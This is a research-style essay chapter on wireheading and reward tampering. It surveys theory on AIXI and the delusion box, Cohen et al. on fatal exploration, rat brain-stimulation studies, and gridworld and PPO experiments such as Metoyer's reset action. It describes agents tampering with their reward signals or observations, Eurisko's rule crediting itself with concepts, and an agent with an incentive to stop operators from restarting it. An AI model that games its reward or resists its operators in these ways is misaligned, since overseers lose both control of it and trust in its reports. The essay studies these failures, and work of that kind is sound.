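In all of these calculations, the agent gets zero reward once something destroys it. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show how much depends on that zero. They study AIXI, the ideal learner that considers every computable world. Its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers may never produce another observation. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, for example, the agent gives itself a 3% chance of dying.

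They prove that a reward maximiser treats this kind of death exactly like an inescapable state where every reward is 0. The agent therefore doesn't need an explicit concept of death to plan around it. They then consider an ideal agent that knows its true environment. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided it has an alternative worth more than zero. If every reward is negative and a fatal action is available, it takes one.

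Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's preferences, because every policy loses the same total. This fails when the agent can die, because a policy that keeps it alive loses the amount at every step, while a fatal policy stops losing it when the agent dies. In the hazard model with a discount factor of 0.99 and a hazard of 0.01, staying alive is worth about 50 if the reward is 1 per step and about −50 if it is −1, in which case the agent would do better to die at once.

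Martin and colleagues give the example of shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. A wireheading agent would then fix its reward at 0, the top of the new range, and living forever would be worth exactly as much as dying. It would have no reason either to defend or to destroy itself. To make even the best possible stream of rewards worse than death, the designer would have to put the whole range below zero, for example between −2 and −1.

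However, the reward for death need not be zero, because a designer can give the agent an explicit model of a death state and choose the reward for being in it. If the designer lowers that reward by as much as all the others, the agent's preferences don't change. Designers can also create the problem by accident, as with the shaping bonus that made stepping into lava attractive.

Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using the effect as a *tripwire*, a mechanism that stops an AI before it becomes dangerous. Once an agent with negative rewards was competent enough to destroy itself, it would have an incentive to do that instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. The designers wouldn't have to specify a forbidden act or enforce a rule that a clever agent might evade. But a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. For example, if it expects its operators to restart it, it has a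 reason to stop them. Martin and colleagues admit that giving the agent a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

The tripwire also works only if the agent cannot write a positive reward. If the agent can put any number into its reward signal, it can replace −1 with 1 and receive that reward at every step. It would then have the same reason to stay alive as any other wireheading agent.

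## Can it guard against threats it has not foreseen?

An agent can only defend itself against dangers it knows about. In the hazard model, the agent knew how likely it was to lose everything at each step and exactly how much a shelter would help. Without that knowledge, wireheading looks much riskier. The argument against it is that an agent absorbed in its own reward stops learning about the world, and then something it didn't expect destroys it. If so, wireheading is a bad policy even for an agent that cares only about reward.

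### Agents that blind themselves

Whether a wireheading agent stops learning depends on which of its inputs it has to falsify. Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser falsifies only its reward, so it can still see threats such as an approaching fire. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to falsify their observations, so while the delusion box is running they see only what they have programmed it to show.

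The prediction-seeker is in the worst position. Ring and Orseau call its problem a "cruel dilemma": it needs information about the world to live longer, but the world is hard to predict, so it makes errors when it looks. It can't ignore its survival either, because in the case they consider, the program that would replace it lets the real observations through, causing errors for a long time. If the agent switches off the box for one step in ten and predicts wrongly each time it looks, it loses a tenth of its utility. A goal-seeker that finds a safe place before switching on the box has to trust that the place stays safe.

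A reward maximiser can also blind itself if it tampers carelessly. A robot that glues a photograph over its only camera to get reward can no longer see its surroundings, whereas one that writes the reward number directly keeps a working camera. Looping falls in between, because the robot that stays in its clean corner behind the sofa still sees accurately but sees only that corner.

An agent that keeps observing the world can also stop exploring it. Ring and Orseau argue that even a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its program unchanged, will do this in some environments. Safe exploration helps such an agent because it plans better against dangers it understands. But suppose the world allows only two actions. Action 1 leaves the agent's program alone. After action 0, the environment deletes the program for one step and then restores it, so the agent loses one step of utility. Once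 the agent considers it likely enough that the world works this way, it never chooses action 0 again, so it won't find out if that action later becomes harmless or becomes the only way to escape a fire.

The agent's choice is reasonable, because each test of action 0 has a known downside and, given the agent's beliefs, is very unlikely to help. An agent that wants only to survive can therefore fail to learn something it needs to know to survive.

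### When the agent misjudges the danger

The hazard model can show how much a false belief costs. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a wireheading agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.999. It can spend a tenth of its time keeping watch. It earns nothing during that time, but the watch halves its hazard rate $h$. Its return with the watch is

$$\frac{0.9}{1-\gamma(1-h/2)}$$

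| Hazard rate per step | Return without the watch | Return with the watch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the true rate) | 91 | 150 |
| 0.0001 (the rate the agent believes) | 909 | 857 |

An agent that knows the true hazard keeps watch and has an expected return of 150. An agent that believes the hazard is 0.0001 does not keep watch, because it expects a return of 909 if it doesn't watch and 857 if it does. Its true expected return is 91. The break-even hazard is about 0.00025, or one in 4,000 steps, so an agent could underestimate the hazard almost fortyfold and still choose to keep watch.

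Experience may not correct the mistake, because the agent learns only from steps it survives. Suppose it starts out thinking that the two hazard rates are equally likely. Watching forever then comes out slightly ahead of never watching, at 504 to 500. But each quiet step makes the lower hazard more probable. If the agent has no evidence except its own survival, never watching comes out ahead after about 26 quiet steps, and the agent stops watching. If the true hazard is 0.01, about 88% of such agents survive long enough to make this mistake.

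The reward doesn't help the agent here, because it is 1 at every step under both hypotheses until the agent is gone. Other observations might help, such as smoke or an engineer's footsteps. An intact reward can also help reveal a problem. A cleaning robot with a failing wheel cleans less and gets less reward, which gives it a reason to examine the wheel before it comes off. A robot that has fixed its reward at 1 has lost this signal, though it may still notice the fault in some other way.

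An agent that knows of a danger therefore does best to wirehead and keep watch. If it fails to foresee a danger, the fault is in its beliefs, and reward alone doesn't correct them. The same failure can occur without wireheading. For a robot that earns 0.6 a step by honest cleaning, every return in the table is 40% lower, and with the same false belief it also declines to keep watch.

The example also assumes that keeping watch reduces the agent's reward. Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser can keep the box set to 1 while it watches, and would then expect a reward of 952 with the watch and 909 without it. Even an agent that badly underestimates the danger should keep watch if doing so doesn't reduce its reward. The agent can still be destroyed by a danger it doesn't know how to watch for, or one it can only discover by taking a risk.

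### Exploring until something fatal happens

More exploration, the obvious remedy, can harm the agent, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can undo every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter instead consider an agent that has a single life, with no restarts, in a world that may contain traps it can't leave.

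They study *asymptotically optimal* agents, which must, with probability 1, eventually do as well as possible from their current position in every world that a computer program could describe. In the strong version, the gap between the agent's expected return and the best available return shrinks to zero. In the weak version, only the average of that gap over time has to shrink to zero. Neither version requires the agent to make up for past mistakes. An agent stuck in a trap where every action earns nothing counts as optimal, because no action would earn more.

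Even this modest guarantee is dangerous. The theorem for the strong version also requires the *No Heaven Assumption*, which rules out any course of action in the real world that brings the agent ever closer to maximal reward. Under this assumption, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. Applied to the agent's destruction, this means that either something destroys the agent or it eventually has no recognisable opportunity left to bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since an advanced agent in the real world that couldn't destroy itself would have lost a great many of its abilities.

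The proof relies on a hypothesis that the agent can never refute. Suppose the agent has tried some behaviour 20 times in a recurring situation. There is a computable world that matches the real one until the agent tries the behaviour for the 21st time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. An agent with a guarantee that covers every computable world has to allow for this one, so it tries again. The same reasoning applies after the 21st attempt and every later one, so the agent tries every behaviour infinitely often. If a behaviour has a 1% chance of killing the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

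The weak version gives a slightly more limited result, which covers fatal opportunities that keep arising for some fixed share of the agent's life but not ones that become ever rarer.

The No Heaven Assumption matters a great deal for wireheading, because a delusion box that can't break is a heaven. An agent that has fixed its reward at 1 and faces no threats has nothing to gain from trying anything else, so the theorem doesn't require it to explore. With a permanent hazard of 0.01 per step that no action can reduce, the box isn't a heaven, and the theorem applies. An asymptotically optimal agent would then have to keep leaving a perfectly good box to try things that might kill it. (According to Cohen and colleagues, the asymptotically optimal agents that people have designed so far would go on trying everything even if a heaven were within reach.)

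"Incapacitated" is also a broad term in the theorem. It covers both an agent sitting helpless in a pit and one that has sealed itself into a fortress with a steady reward of 0.9 and no way left to harm itself. The fortress might be a very good outcome by the agent's own standard.

An agent that maximises expected reward by its own beliefs can avoid the problem by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI that chooses between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent believes there is a 50% chance that the second action will never give 1 and a 25% chance that it does so from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, and returns scaled so that a perfect future is worth 1, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never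 trying it, so the agent should explore early. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that this action will never give 1 rises to about 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should never try again, and it will miss the higher reward if the second action starts giving 1 at step 150.

Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't try, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing out.

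They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less, provided there is a limit to how far ahead it looks. In a simple simulated world with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger, since a person may never carry out some complicated and fatal sequence of actions simply because it is so unfamiliar.

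This arrangement makes sense for a robot that is meant to clean, but it is less useful to a wireheading robot, because its mentor is probably the person most likely to remove the photograph from the camera.

### The rats that missed their meals

People often cite self-starving rats as evidence that wireheading kills. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats access to both food and electrical brain stimulation. Shizgal's review of brain stimulation research, *On the neural computation of utility*, cites this experiment as one of two in which rats gave up their only chance to eat that day to keep stimulating the lateral hypothalamus. The feeding schedule matters because a rat that kept stimulating itself while food was available couldn't eat later that day.

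Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested the same choice with food and water. They used 16 rats that already pressed a lever readily for electric current to the brain. A rat went without water for 23½ hours a day, then had 30 minutes to earn it by pressing a second lever on the opposite wall. Once its pressing for water was steady, the experimenters switched on both levers for four days. They later repeated the procedure with food pellets. A rat counted as depriving itself if it pressed for water or food at less than half its earlier rate on all four days and showed no sign of recovering.

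Eight of the 16 rats deprived themselves almost completely of water, and the same eight deprived themselves of food. The other eight kept pressing for both. Seven of the self-deprivers had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a major pathway of the brain's reward system, and the eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle. The self-deprivers had also pressed faster for current before the competition began, which suggests that the current was more rewarding for them. But reward strength and electrode site were correlated, so Rossi and Stutz couldn't separate the two effects.

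They also tested whether the current took away the rats' appetite. During the competition, they had recorded when each rat stimulated itself. They then left only the food or water lever working and replayed the same pattern of current, which the rat now received without doing anything for it. This didn't substantially reduce how much the rats ate or drank. They concluded that the current competes with food as a stronger reward and doesn't satisfy hunger. Shizgal suggests that the current signals how good something is but not what it is. If so, a rat can tell that the lever delivers something valuable without being able to tell that it isn't food.

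The danger also depends on how long the levers are available. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave one rat access to the current around the clock for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, about 840,000 in all, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test. It could hardly have survived that long without drinking, so it presumably met its needs between presses.

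A much later experiment removed the lever. Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, stimulated the medial forebrain bundle of 12 rats continuously for three to six weeks, with food and water always available. The rats ate about 25% less for up to 20 days and lost 4–6% of their weight, but regained it within 16 to 25 days of the start, while the stimulation continued. Their water intake didn't change. Furlanetti and colleagues also point out that later experimenters got similar self-starvation without brain stimulation, in rats that lived in activity wheels and could eat only at restricted times.

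Furlanetti and colleagues write that their results "unambiguously refute" the idea that the reward from this stimulation overrides the need to eat. I think that goes too far, because their rats never had to choose between current and food and, as the researchers acknowledge, couldn't learn to link the current to anything they did. The experiment does show that an animal can receive weeks of current in this pathway without starving. Together with the tape test, it suggests that the rats that starve do so because they have to *work* for the current during the only half hour when they could be working for food.

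Self-starvation is therefore a better analogy for looping than for tampering. A robot that has to keep picking up its toy to earn the bonus may let its battery run flat, but one that has written a 1 into its reward memory is free to plug itself in. Hunger is also one of the most predictable dangers in an animal's life, so the rats weren't facing an unforeseen threat in the usual sense. They had a working hunger signal, but a stronger signal overrode it. Their behavior is evidence about how a learner acts when one immediate reward outweighs everything else, and much weaker evidence about a planner that can work out that it will starve.

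### Why animals get bored

Most animals don't die this way in nature, and Tomasik offers an evolutionary explanation. He argues that without boredom or some other form of diminishing reward, a reinforcement learner may keep exploiting a single source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or dehydration. The tenth berry improves an animal's chances of leaving offspring less than the first, so an animal whose reward declines accordingly will move on to water, shelter or a mate at about the right time. If a drug is common enough in the animals' surroundings, evolution will also eventually favour those that don't find it very rewarding.

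This seems right for needs that an animal can meet by dividing its time. Boredom helps less with rare dangers. A bored agent goes out to look around, and it may notice the fire early or walk into something worse. Its boredom doesn't reflect which is more likely unless its ancestors met the same dangers often enough for selection to set boredom at a useful level. A new kind of machine has no such ancestors. Its developers can discard versions that get stuck, but they can only select against failures they have seen.

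Tampering can also bypass boredom. If a designer makes the reward for a repeated act shrink, an agent can still get its full reward every time by overwriting the reward number after the reduction has been applied. Something similar may explain why Olds's rat with a septal electrode was eventually sated for the day, while the one with a hypothalamic electrode was not.

### Who loses when the agent dies?

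Evolution selects for surviving offspring rather than for the reward an animal collects, so selection against wireheading doesn't show that wireheading is bad for the reward maximiser itself. Whether an early death counts against wireheading depends on which of the three standards of optimality we use.

An agent calculates its expected reward from its beliefs, so it leaves out an unforeseen danger or gives it almost no weight. The agent that expected 909 and declined the watch followed its optimal policy given those beliefs.

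The designer wants the robot to clean, so the main loss comes when it stops cleaning. If it is destroyed a month later, the designer loses only the machine, because it was no longer doing its job. The designer may be relieved if the robot would otherwise have built a fortress.

Vulnerability counts against wireheading when we judge it by the agent's expected reward under the true odds. Suppose honest cleaning yields a reward of 0.6 a step, and the robot learns enough by moving around the flat to halve its hazard from 0.01 to 0.005. With a discount factor of 0.999, cleaning has a true expected return of about 100, compared with 91 for wireheading without a watch, so the robot would get more reward by doing its job. If cleaning taught it nothing about the danger, its return from cleaning would be only 55, well below the 91 from wireheading. Wireheading with a watch has the highest return, at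 150, but the robot will choose it only if it has some idea of how much danger it is in.

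## Do small learning agents wirehead only when it pays?

The robot in these calculations always finds the policy with the highest expected return given its beliefs. A real program that learns by trial and error, or plans with limited computing power, may not. It can miss a chance to tamper that would bring it a huge reward, or fall into tampering or looping that brings it less reward than its task would. Researchers have produced both failures in programs small enough to run on a personal computer.

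### The rule that took the credit

Eurisko, the self-modifying program that its author sometimes found "dead" in the morning, also found a subtler way to exploit its scoring system. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) explains that every concept and rule of thumb had a number for its worth, up to 1,000, and a slot that named its creator. When Eurisko was designing fleets for a war game, for example, it cut the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that armour stopped them easily. During one run, the worth of a newly discovered rule kept rising because all the rule did was find the most valuable new concepts and enter its own name as their creator.

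This tampered with the data behind the rule's score and raised its rating a great deal, but nothing in Eurisko planned it. The program produced variations on its rules and favoured those that scored well, so a rule that falsified the record had an advantage as soon as it appeared. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* that he let the program edit its own control code in the hope of useful changes, but that this "has always resulted in bugs". The exploits were therefore two malfunctions among many. According to Yampolskiy, Lenat responded by separating the code that judged the rules from the code that Eurisko could change.

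### A tile with an enormous reward

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents small approximations of AIXI that run in a web browser. The agent moves through a maze, looking for a dispenser that sometimes gives a reward. One maze also contains a blue tile that sets every later reward to about 10<sup>16</sup>, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser as usual until the tile is within six steps, then heads straight for the tile. Once it gets there, every action gives the maximum reward, and the agent stops doing anything useful.

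Majha and colleagues extended this simulation to other kinds of tampering. In different versions, their tile overwrote the reward, replaced the reward function, fed the agent false observations, or changed how the world produced observations. The agents wireheaded in each version. In mazes from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20, agents with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, while those that planned far enough ahead wireheaded consistently.

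These agents know the whole maze from the start except for the dispenser's position. The simulations therefore test whether a planner will take an enormous reward that it can foresee, not whether a learner would discover the tile. With 10<sup>16</sup> on offer, it would be surprising if the planner didn't take it. Another of Aslanides's agents shows how a false belief can prevent discovery. It initially believed that the neighbouring squares were very probably traps where it would lose 5 points a step forever. It would lose only 1 point a step by waiting, so it never left its corner. With the same belief, it would never have reached a blue tile either.

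### The snake and the drug

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had agents learn from experience to play Snake, a game in which a snake grows when it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The 8 × 8 grid always contained ordinary food and a "drug". Food gave a reward of 20 and made the snake one cell longer. In one experiment the drug gave 30 and added four cells, and in another it gave 120 and added eight. The drug gave more immediate reward than food but less for each cell of growth, and a long snake soon runs out of room. In a control experiment the drug did nothing.

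Agents in the control experiment scored much higher than agents with either working drug. Behzadan and colleagues take this as evidence that addictive behaviour can emerge in a learning agent. But the agents with a working drug ate only slightly more of it than of the food, and the difference wasn't significant. The experimenters also judged the agents by total score, although the agents learned with a discount factor of 0.9, which reduces a reward 20 steps away to about an eighth of its value. With that discounting, taking a reward of 120 now at the risk of an early death may have been a good choice.

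The experiment doesn't really test the paper's theory either. The paper derives a condition that would guarantee addiction. To meet it on this grid, a drug must be worth more than 55 times as much as food. The strongest drug was worth six times as much, although the paper describes it as meeting the condition. Eating the drug also leaves the reward signal intact, so it isn't wireheading in the strict sense.

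### A reward with a ceiling

To find out whether a learner wireheads only when doing so is worthwhile, we need to know how much reward the best policy would get. Metoyer's preprint is the most useful of these studies because it calculates this, although only after the experiments.

The agents worked on two small grid tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid. Only finishing the task earns a reward, which is up to 1 depending on speed. An untrained agent rarely finishes by chance, so Metoyer added a second reward to guide it.

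This reward comes from relieving three simulated needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, picking up the key clears the need to grasp, and opening the door clears the need to open. The agent's *drive* is the sum of the squares of its needs,

$$D=h_1^2+h_2^2+h_3^2$$

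which is 0.75 at the start. The reward at each step is the fall in the drive, so it is negative when the needs grow. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the agent's return from this reward is

$$(D_0-D_1)+\gamma(D_1-D_2)+\gamma^2(D_2-D_3)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}(D_{T-1}-D_T)$$

Every drive between the first and the last appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

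$$D_0-(1-\gamma)\left(D_1+\gamma D_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\right)-\gamma^{T-1}D_T$$

A drive is never negative, so everything after $D_0$ can only reduce the total. Whatever the agent does, it can't get more than 0.75 from relieving its needs. (The cancellation is the one that makes potential-based shaping safe.)

Metoyer then gave some agents a way to tamper. In those runs, one of the seven actions, which normally does nothing in these tasks, reset all three needs to zero. The ceiling still holds because zero is an ordinary value of the drive. An agent that resets its needs on the first step gets the full 0.75 immediately. If it then waits 20 steps while each need grows by 1/160 a step, it loses about 0.047, and resetting again only recovers that loss.

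An agent that never finishes the task therefore has a total return of at most 0.75. To estimate the return from finishing, Metoyer took 200 layouts of each task, found the shortest solution to each by computer search, and added a press at the start and sometimes another just before the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best of these routes had a return of at least 1.462 on every layout, about twice the maximum without finishing. The optimal policy thus presses once or twice and also does the task. On a smaller grid without the need to explore, where Metoyer could calculate the optimum directly, tampering added only 0.012 to the return when needs grew at 1/160 a step.

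### Two runs in eighty

The agents learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Each run lasted 2 million steps. PPO can rescale its estimates of how much better or worse than expected each action was, so that they have a similar spread in every batch of experience. Metoyer tried DoorKey with and without this rescaling. A run counts as solved if the agent finished the task in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

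| Task | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved with the reset | Solved without the reset | Solved with the task reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

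In DoorKey, agents with the reset solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, they solved it in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. Metoyer had expected about 6 of the 20 runs with the reset to succeed.

With the reset available, the DoorKey agents usually got the key (in 73–92% of episodes, depending on the setting) but rarely opened the door (14–17%). Episodes averaged more than 600 of the permitted 640 steps. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the 200 layouts, their drive averaged between 0.018 and 0.043, and they collected 93–96% of the 0.75 available from relieving their needs. Their total return was at most about 0.72, less than half the return available from the best routes.

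### Learning to tamper or failing to learn

These agents' policies were close to random, so Metoyer warns against concluding that they became addicted to the reset. *Entropy* measures this randomness. For seven actions, it ranges from 0, when the agent always makes the same choice, to about 1.95, when it chooses all seven equally often. In DoorKey, the typical agent scored between 1.84 and 1.94 with the reset, depending on the setting, and between 0.07 and 1.14 without it.

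An agent choosing at random would press the reset on 14% of steps. When needs grew at 1/160 a step, the trained agents pressed it on only 6% or 10% of steps, depending on rescaling. They pressed it more often than chance only when needs grew faster, on 27% or 19% of steps. Metoyer's labels make the tampering sound more deliberate than these rates do. All 80 agents counted as "tamper-loopers" because they pressed the reset more than five times an episode, but a random agent would press it about 91 times in 640 steps.

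The reset didn't make the agents forget a skill either. Of the 80 agents, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps, but 77 of those still failed. Only 7 of the 77 had partly learned the task before getting worse. The other 70 had reached the goal by chance and never learned to return to it reliably.

These agents look vulnerable to wireheading on Majha and colleagues' behavioural test, because they behave very differently when they can't reach their own needs. But the test can't distinguish an agent that has learned to tamper from one that hasn't learned anything else because it had an easy source of reward.

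Metoyer offers an explanation without testing it. A random agent already presses often enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the 0.75. It can gain a little more by timing its presses better, while the reward for reaching the goal is large but rare. PPO may then lose the signal from the goal among the frequent small rewards for pressing.

The reset also removes the guidance that the extra reward should provide. At the start of an episode, opening the door earns at least 0.25, because it clears a need of 0.5 or more. Seven steps after a press, with needs growing at 1/160 a step, the need to open is only about 0.044, and clearing it earns about 0.002. Losing this guidance could alone explain the failures in DoorKey without rescaling, where agents with only the task reward never learned either. It can't explain the other failures, because with rescaling, agents with only the task reward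 solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs and KeyCorridor in all 20. The reset must have done some further harm.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer next charged the DoorKey agents for each press, with needs growing at 1/160 a step and rescaling on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
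| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

On the small grid, the optimal policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114. At a penalty of 0.01, it still presses once, at the start. The learning agents instead pressed about 27 times an episode at that penalty, losing a total of 0.27, and in most runs never learned the task. At 0.1, every agent learned it, though more slowly than agents without the reset. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 would learn it. Learners evidently respond to the penalty for tampering, but the experiments don't narrow down how large it must be between 0.01, which was too low, and 0.1, which was high enough.

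This remedy is easier to use in a grid than elsewhere, because the designer knew which action was tampering and could subtract the penalty from the task reward, which the agent could not alter. The designer of a household robot would have to recognise every way of tampering to penalise it, and someone who could do that might simply block them all.

### Loops that lose reward

Agents without the reset sometimes neglected the task in a different way. They kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because the need to grasp grows back. In DoorKey with rescaling, none of the 20 agents ended up doing this when needs grew at 1/160 a step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. All nine unsolved runs without the reset in the results table ended in this loop.

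Unlike the boat that circled a lagoon for points, these agents scored poorly on their own reward. At the fastest growth rate, 1/20 a step, their average discounted return was −0.94, because the needs to explore and open rose almost to their maximum while the agents juggled the key. The best solutions that Metoyer checked were worth at least 0.97. Standing still would have been worth about −2.14, so the loop was better than doing nothing. The loop seems to be a real case of the local maximum that Yampolskiy described.

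Metoyer tried to predict which agents would loop from a formula for how much drive the loop saves. According to the formula, lowering the discount factor to 0.95 should have left at most 2 of 10 agents looping, but 7 still looped, the same number as before. Starting agents in the goal room early in training didn't reduce looping either, since 10 of 20 looped, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise. This counts against the idea that agents loop because they fall into the loop before they find the goal. In KeyCorridor, agents repeatedly picked up the key early in training but then almost always stopped, and all of them learned the task.

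These were among the 9 of Metoyer's 23 hypotheses that the results didn't support. The paper reports every prediction, and for most rounds Metoyer recorded a digital fingerprint of the predictions before training began, though no outside party confirmed the dates. The failed predictions make the paper a more credible record of what happened. They also show that a loop's value was a poor predictor of whether an agent would learn it.

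### The policy that training reaches

An optimal policy depends on the reward, the environment and the discount factor. The policy an agent learns also depends on the learning algorithm, its settings and what the agent happens to encounter early on. So an agent may fail to wirehead even when wireheading would yield more reward, as with the weaker planners in Majha and colleagues' mazes, or it may give up a task that would have yielded more reward than wireheading, as with Metoyer's agents. The formal results on which agents would decline to wirehead assume that the agent plans well, so they don't show that a learner that never plans that well would also decline.

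Metoyer's results do not show how common this failure is. Apart from the rescaling, all the main comparisons used one learning algorithm with one set of settings. PPO includes a small bonus for staying random, and Metoyer didn't test whether changing it would have prevented the failures, which matters a great deal because the failed policies are nearly random. A bug also caused the door detection to miss every opening in the first episode of each of the 16 copies of the environment that a run used. It affected agents with and without the reset, but nobody knows whether fixing it would change the counts.

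The best routes were calculated for an agent that could see the whole grid, while the real agents saw only a patch. This limitation is less serious than it looks, because agents without the reset solved DoorKey from the same limited view in about 20 steps, and an agent with the reset could have done the same by never pressing it.

Other studies that Metoyer describes differ in whether the exploit was worth learning. It was in Hilda Osei's 2026 cleaning gridworld, where an agent earned almost the maximum reward by manipulating a sensor and never achieved the real objective. In 2019, Yuri Burda and colleagues tested curious agents, which earned reward for seeing things they couldn't predict. Giving them a "noisy TV" and an action to change the channel drastically slowed their learning, although some still found the task. Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao reported in 2026 that language-model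 agents settled on locally rewarding strategies during training before they discovered safer ones. Adding a little randomness had no effect, and adding a lot destabilised the training.

A designer who finds an agent tampering therefore can't assume that tampering is the best policy for its reward. Searching for the best route is feasible in an 8 × 8 grid but rarely in anything larger. An easier check is to train the agent again with the shortcut blocked, as Metoyer did, and compare the returns. If the second agent earns more, and the first could have done the same things, then the first was giving up reward by neglecting its task. If the second earns less, the result is unclear, because its training may have failed too.

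## Do language models seek reward for its own sake?

Metoyer's agents collected most of the reward available from the reset while choosing their actions almost at random, so a program can tamper with its reward without anything like a desire for it. The question is harder for language models, because they can reason about rewards and graders in plain English, and some do so at length while they work.

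Developers train a language model to predict text, then often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader might be a set of software tests, a person or a second model. The score goes to the algorithm, and the model usually doesn't see it.

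Developers usually stop scoring and updating a language model when they release it, so a released chatbot usually has no reward signal to seize. *Two notions of a goal* contrasts such an agent, which only chooses actions once deployed, with people, who keep learning from reward as they act. "Wireheading" in a language model mostly refers to something it does during training, or to a habit or goal that training leaves behind.

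### What a reward does to a network

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training probably won't leave behind a goal of getting reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. (People are a mixed case. He guesses in a footnote that most of them would take the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.)

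Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The network is dealing with rubbish and bins at that moment, so the update strengthens whatever led to the act, such as a rule for grabbing rubbish in the middle of the camera picture. Suppose the AI later works out that the button causes the updates. Pressing it would train the AI to press it more, but no earlier update has reinforced a thought about the button, so Turner sees no reason why the AI would care about it. The AI even has a reason to avoid the button, since it can predict that an AI obsessed with it would leave rubbish on the floor. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent declined to rewrite itself for the same reason, but its designer had supplied its utility function, whereas Turner's AI has to get its goal from training.

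Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with an optimal policy, but they assume it takes every possibility into account. Turner points out that such an algorithm would send you to the other side of the world for a drug you had never tried, if the drug was rewarding enough. Real learners try very little of what they could do. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of overwriting its grader on each attempt. Over a million attempts, the chance that it does so at least once is about 0.1%, and if it never does, the algorithm can't reinforce that behavior.

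Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training also selects for whatever goes with reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in the training world, an agent that chases red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Turner also makes the same comparison with evolution as Cohen's interviewers.

Turner limits his claim in several ways. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but doesn't think any real training process leads towards AIXI. In 2023 he added that the essay concerns *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly without planning through a model of the world. He also accepts that if the AI presses the button by accident early in training, the update will make it more likely to press it again. He therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what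 pressing it would do.

### Models that have read about reward

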